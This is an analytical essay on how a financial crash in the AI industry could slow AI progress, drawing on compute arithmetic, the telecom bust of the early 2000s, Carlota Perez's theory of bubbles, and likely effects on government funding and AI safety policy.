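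Revenue from customers would also keep some laboratories going. Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts its spending on computing and infrastructure at almost $10 billion. The company could probably keep paying for the compute it had, but it could not keep quadrupling that spending every year, because after one year the bill would be about $40 billion a quarter. OpenAI spends far more than it earns, so it would have to shrink.

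The hyperscalers can pay for most of their current construction themselves. Shane Greenstein, a Harvard economist, told Transformer that before the boom they held huge amounts of cash and would not spend it. Mark Zuckerberg controls the shareholder vote at Meta, so nervous investors could not force him to stop building.

### A laboratory with a fixed stock of chips

Suppose a laboratory can't get any more chips, and its largest training run so far used 10 percent of the chips it has for three months. A run on all of them for six months would use 20 times as much compute. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) finds that the training compute of leading language models grows fivefold a year. At that rate, a 20-fold increase takes about 22 months, so the laboratory could stay on the trend for that long with the chips it already has.

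It can do this only once, and the full version is very expensive. The table assumes that half of the chips normally serve customers, which is Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI in 2025, and that 40 percent run experiments.

| Plan | Training run | Experiments | Customers | Increase in training compute | Time the old trend would need |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 10% for 3 months | 40% | 50% | | |
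| Keep all customers | 30% for 6 months | 20% | 50% | 6-fold | 13 months |
| Serve half as much | 55% for 6 months | 20% | 25% | 11-fold | 18 months |
| Stop everything else | 100% for 6 months | 0% | 0% | 20-fold | 22 months |

A laboratory with Anthropic's revenue would lose about $34 billion if it stopped serving customers for six months, and many of them would not come back. It could hardly afford those losses after a crash, so the plan that keeps all customers is the most realistic.

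Stopping experiments does less harm at first and more later. If the laboratory's methods normally improve threefold a year, six months without experiments would leave them about 1.7 times less efficient than they would have been, so the 20-fold run would be equivalent to only about a 12-fold one. The laboratory would also have no new ideas ready for the following model. Once it returned the chips to serving customers and running experiments, its next training run would be smaller than the last.

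Training for longer than six months would help somewhat. Epoch AI puts the longest sensible training run at about nine months, which would make the increase 30-fold. Beyond that, a developer usually does better to start later with better chips and methods. If no better chips are coming, there is less reason to wait, so longer runs make more sense. Training runs were already getting about 1.4 times longer each year, though, so some of this gain would have come without a crash.

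AI laboratories may have more spare computing capacity than usual. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't* notes that data center construction continued while training runs grew more slowly, so a developer had more chips relative to the size of its runs.

Chip failures matter little during a single training run, but they add up over several years. If a tenth of the chips fail each year and nobody replaces them, 81 percent are left after two years and 59 percent after five. A laboratory that waited five years to use all its chips would get a 12-fold increase instead of a 20-fold one. After a purely financial crash, it could buy spares from failed companies. Microsoft has also reduced the problem for itself. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in late 2025 that the company had begun to spread out its purchases so that its chips would not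 all become obsolete at once, according to *The big wrinkle in the multitrillion-dollar AI buildout* (2025).

### The telecom bust

The best-documented precedent is the collapse of the telecommunications industry after 2000. *Boom and Bust in Telecommunications* (Couper, Hejkal and Wolman, 2003) dates the boom from 1997, when new technology and new regulation had made the industry's future very hard to forecast. According to *Fundamental instability* (Noam, 2006), capital investment fell by half in the bust, the US industry cut more than 180,000 jobs, and telecom equipment makers, some of which had lent heavily to their own customers, collapsed.

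Internet traffic had doubled each year before the dot-com crash and kept doubling after it. Odlyzko estimates in *Measurements and Mismeasurements and the Dynamics of Data Traffic Growth* that the main US networks carried 20,000 to 35,000 terabytes in December 2000 and 80,000 to 140,000 two years later. Cisco's worldwide figures, reproduced on an archived Wikipedia page called *Internet traffic*, rose nearly 18-fold from 2000 to 2004, slightly faster than doubling each year.

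Investors lost money because they had expected traffic to grow tenfold a year. Odlyzko finds that from the end of 1997 to the end of 2001, the potential capacity of US long-distance fiber grew about 500-fold, while demand grew about fourfold. The total miles of fiber grew only fivefold. The other factor of 100 came from equipment that sent many colors of light through the same strand. This helps explain why *Excessive(?) Entry of National Telecom Networks, 1990-2001* concludes that companies did not physically build too many networks. AI chips carry a similar risk, because a new generation that does several times as much work can turn a shortage into a surplus without any new data centers.

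The surplus made long-distance capacity very cheap. Noam reports that circuit prices fell by 50 to 70 percent a year between 1998 and 2003, and that some companies left more than 90 percent of their fiber unused. Network Computing's *VoIP Lights Up "Dark Fiber"* (April 2006) found that growing demand, led by internet phone calls, was starting to use it up. YouTube, which opened to the public in 2005, and Netflix, which began streaming films in 2007, sent enormous amounts of data over networks that other companies' investors had paid for.

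The precedent gives more reason to expect continued use of AI than continued progress. Noam also writes that telecom research and development "withered". Internet users hardly noticed, because existing equipment could already carry far more traffic than they produced. An AI industry could likewise gain users every year while its models barely improved.

### Perez's theory of bubbles

Carlota Perez, an economist at University College London, argues that this sequence is normal. In the early decades of a technological revolution, financiers pour money into the new industries until they have built too much and the market crashes. Then governments and companies learn to use what the boom left behind, and a "golden age" of broad growth follows. The bubble is useful because it pays for complete networks before anybody can run them at a profit. "I have not seen a golden age happening without a crash,"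 she says in The Irish Times' *Brace for a crash before the golden age of AI* (2025). Perez, in *Technological Revolutions and the Role of Government*, lists these cases:

| Bubble | Recession | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Canals | 1793–97 | Rapid British growth |
| Railways | 1848–50 | The Victorian boom |
| "Gilded Age" bubbles | 1890–95 | The Belle Époque in Europe and the Progressive Era in the US |
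| The 1920s boom in cars, housing, radio and electricity | 1929–33 in Europe, 1929–43 in the US | The postwar golden age |
| Dot-com mania and the finance boom after it | From 2007 | Not yet clear |

Perez's theory rests on only five cases, and the last is not over. Roehner (2003) enjoyed her book *Technological Revolutions and Financial Capital* but pointed out in a review that a theory with more variables than cases can't support firm conclusions. He also wanted more data, because most of the book's evidence is descriptive. In addition, the list includes only technologies that succeeded. Expert systems also boomed and crashed in the 1980s, but no golden age followed.

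AI's place in the sequence isn't obvious either. *What Is AI's Place in History?* (Perez, 2024) treats it as part of the computer revolution that began in the 1970s, much as plastics were part of the age of mass production. On that view, the crash her theory requires may already have happened, in 2000 or 2008, and the theory offers little guidance about another. Lü Peng, whom Perez's website quotes in *In the press*, draws the more pessimistic lesson from her work that a technology that never becomes good enough to be viable won't recover after the crash.

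### Why AI data centers may leave less behind

Unused fiber still worked when companies began to need it five or six years after the crash. Most of the cost had gone into digging trenches and laying ducts, which last for decades, and the owners could increase the capacity of an old strand by changing the equipment at its ends. Britain's railway investors of the 1840s also lost heavily, but Andrew Odlyzko, a historian of technology bubbles, told Transformer that the country used nearly all the lines they had built.

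An AI chip that sat idle from 2027 to 2032 would be close to worthless. Greenstein expects AI data centers to have a useful life of perhaps three to five years. He adds that their chips are poor at ordinary computing and that many of the sites are far from users because owners chose them for cheap land and power.

Distance is probably the weakest of these objections. A reader of the Transformer article replied that a signal takes about 50 milliseconds to travel from San Francisco to New Orleans and back, while ChatGPT took about 530 milliseconds to begin an answer. Most users would not notice the added delay.

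Perez objects for a different reason. Railways and fiber opened new markets to everybody, whereas she compares AI data centers to "very expensive steel plants or hydroelectric plants", which only make a product. Her comparison still leaves some hope, since a hydroelectric plant can run for a century. About a third of the cost of an AI campus goes into buildings and power supply, which also last for decades and are the part of the boom most like fiber ducts. A buyer in 2032 could replace the old chips and keep the grid connection, which took years to obtain.

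### Whether governments would pay instead

A government could probably rescue AI research but not the whole build-out. OpenAI and Anthropic were spending roughly $90 billion a year on compute in late 2026. If half of that went to research, a government could keep both companies' research computers running for about $45 billion a year, less than a twentieth of the roughly $1 trillion US military budget. It probably could not replace the five largest builders, which planned to invest up to $828 billion in 2026. At the height of the Apollo program in 1966, NASA received about 4.4 percent of US federal spending, a share that would be about $300 billion today.

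Rivalry with China would be the strongest motive for governments to keep funding AI after a crash. Chatham House's *How an AI bubble bursting could erode US tech dominance* (2025) argues that China could benefit in the long term if an American bubble burst. Fear of Japan led the United States and Britain to start AI programs in the 1980s, and fear of China could lead them to do so again.

However, the political case for AI would be weakest just after a crash. Leicht notes that AI companies already depend on governments to buy AI and to set favorable rules on energy, permits and copyright. Politicians give that support because they believe AI is important. If they stopped believing this after a crash, or if the crash made data centers even less popular, public funding could fall along with private funding.

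Perez expects the state to return after a crash. In *Financial bubbles and economic crises*, Perez and Rutherford describe a free-market period followed by one in which government is active again. But she has in mind a government that regulates, subsidizes greener investment and spreads the benefits. Those policies would help people use AI but would fund few chips for the leading laboratories.

### Three cases

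How much a crash slowed AI would depend on spending and chip deliveries. The table starts with 100 units of computing power worldwide. Owners bought 60 of those units in the latest year. In the flat-spending case, each dollar buys 30 percent more computing power every year. In the severe case, a tenth of the chips fail each year.

| Case | Compute after three years | Likely effect on progress |
|---|---|---|
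| Share prices fall but spending grows as before | about 1,760 | A delay of months at most |
| Spending stays flat | about 410 | Roughly half the earlier pace, after a year or two with little visible change |
| Spending falls sharply and no new chips arrive | about 73 | Close to a stall by the third year, unless AI does much of the research |

A fall in share prices would hurt shareholders far more than research. Nvidia's shares lost about half their value in 2022, the year OpenAI released ChatGPT. Research would be in danger if prices stayed low long enough to frighten lenders and then the hyperscalers.

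If spending stayed flat for three years, the world's compute would still quadruple, because companies would keep buying chips and the chips would keep improving. That is two doublings instead of slightly more than four. If progress slows in proportion to compute, as the time-horizon model predicts, its pace would halve. Laboratories could hide the slowdown at first by giving more of their chips to training. Transformer points out that hardly any forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with human-level ability across most kinds of mental work, allow for a drop in investment, so many of them would prove too early in a case like this.

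The third case combines two disasters, such as a credit crisis and a blockade of Taiwan. The two are not independent, because a blockade could cause a credit crisis. They would offset each other slightly, since companies that ran out of money would free up used chips when new ones were unavailable. But a laboratory without investors would have to keep serving customers, so it could not put all its chips into one training run. It might manage to make its training runs six times larger, and then have to rely on better methods, with fewer chips for testing them.

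### Whether the present approach would survive

A crash would most threaten the present approach if it happened because larger models had stopped being better. In *'We could hit a wall'*, a January 2026 *Guardian* article by Milmo, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks, calls this a "clear possibility", although an unlikely one. David Bader, a computer scientist whom Milmo also interviewed, compares building ever more data centers to trying to reach the moon with taller ladders. Each step in the present approach costs several times as much as the last, so investors have to believe in the next one before they see any results. If they lost that belief for five years, the chips would wear out and the teams would break up. Anyone who wanted to try again would have to buy everything new, with money from people who remembered the losses. After 1986, the breakthrough in neural networks took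 another 26 years.

The argument for expecting only a delay is that a crash can happen even while the technology works. Leicht observes that some investors have bet on a few countries running AI for the whole world, while others have bet on every country needing its own data centers. Both cannot be right, so one group will lose money however good AI becomes. Rising interest rates or too much debt could also end the boom without revealing anything about larger models.

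After such a crash, the knowledge would remain and become cheaper to use. If better chips and methods together halved the cost of a given result each year, a training run that cost $1 billion before the crash would cost about $63 million four years later. Many companies could afford to repeat it and then go further. AI also has customers who pay more than $100 billion a year, which neural networks lacked in 1986. As the analyst Benedict Evans tells Milmo, people don't have to believe in AGI to think that AI will change advertising, search and software.

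As of late 2026, the case for a delay is the stronger of the two. Epoch AI's index shows the best models still gaining about 14 points a year, so a crash soon would more likely come from financial problems than from a stall in technical progress. That judgment would change if several laboratories trained much larger models and saw little improvement.

### Effects on AI safety and policy

In an essay written soon after the release of GPT-5 in 2025, Leicht says he thinks a crash would hurt AI policy more than AI itself. Specialists gained influence by correctly telling politicians that AI would advance faster than most people expected. Many politicians do not separate the technology from the share prices, so they would take a crash as proof that the specialists had exaggerated.

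Leicht expects rules against catastrophic risks to lose a lot of support, because the case for them usually assumes very rapid progress. Policies that favor the industry, such as faster permits for data centers, would also lose support. Populist politicians would find it easier to dismiss expert advice and campaign for crude restrictions. But he believes the leading developers would carry on, because most of the money for the next few years of construction is already committed. Governments would then relax while the risks kept growing.

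Funding for safety research could also shrink. Much of it comes from philanthropists who made their fortunes in technology, some of whom own stakes in AI companies. If those stakes lost half their value, grants would probably fall just as safety advocates were losing credibility. Laboratories short of cash would have more reason to release models before they had finished testing them and to cut safety teams, which bring in little revenue.

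A slower pace would also give researchers more time to make AI safe, and outside researchers could rent chips for less. Some campaigners want to prepare for a crash because they expect weakened companies to find it harder to resist restrictions and an angry public to demand them. Leicht would be wary of that anger, but he also sees a possible benefit, because policy might stop following product launches and pay more attention to models that companies use only internally. He advises specialists who made bold predictions to say little until the argument has moved on, since denying that they ever promised rising share prices would only remind politicians of their other promises.
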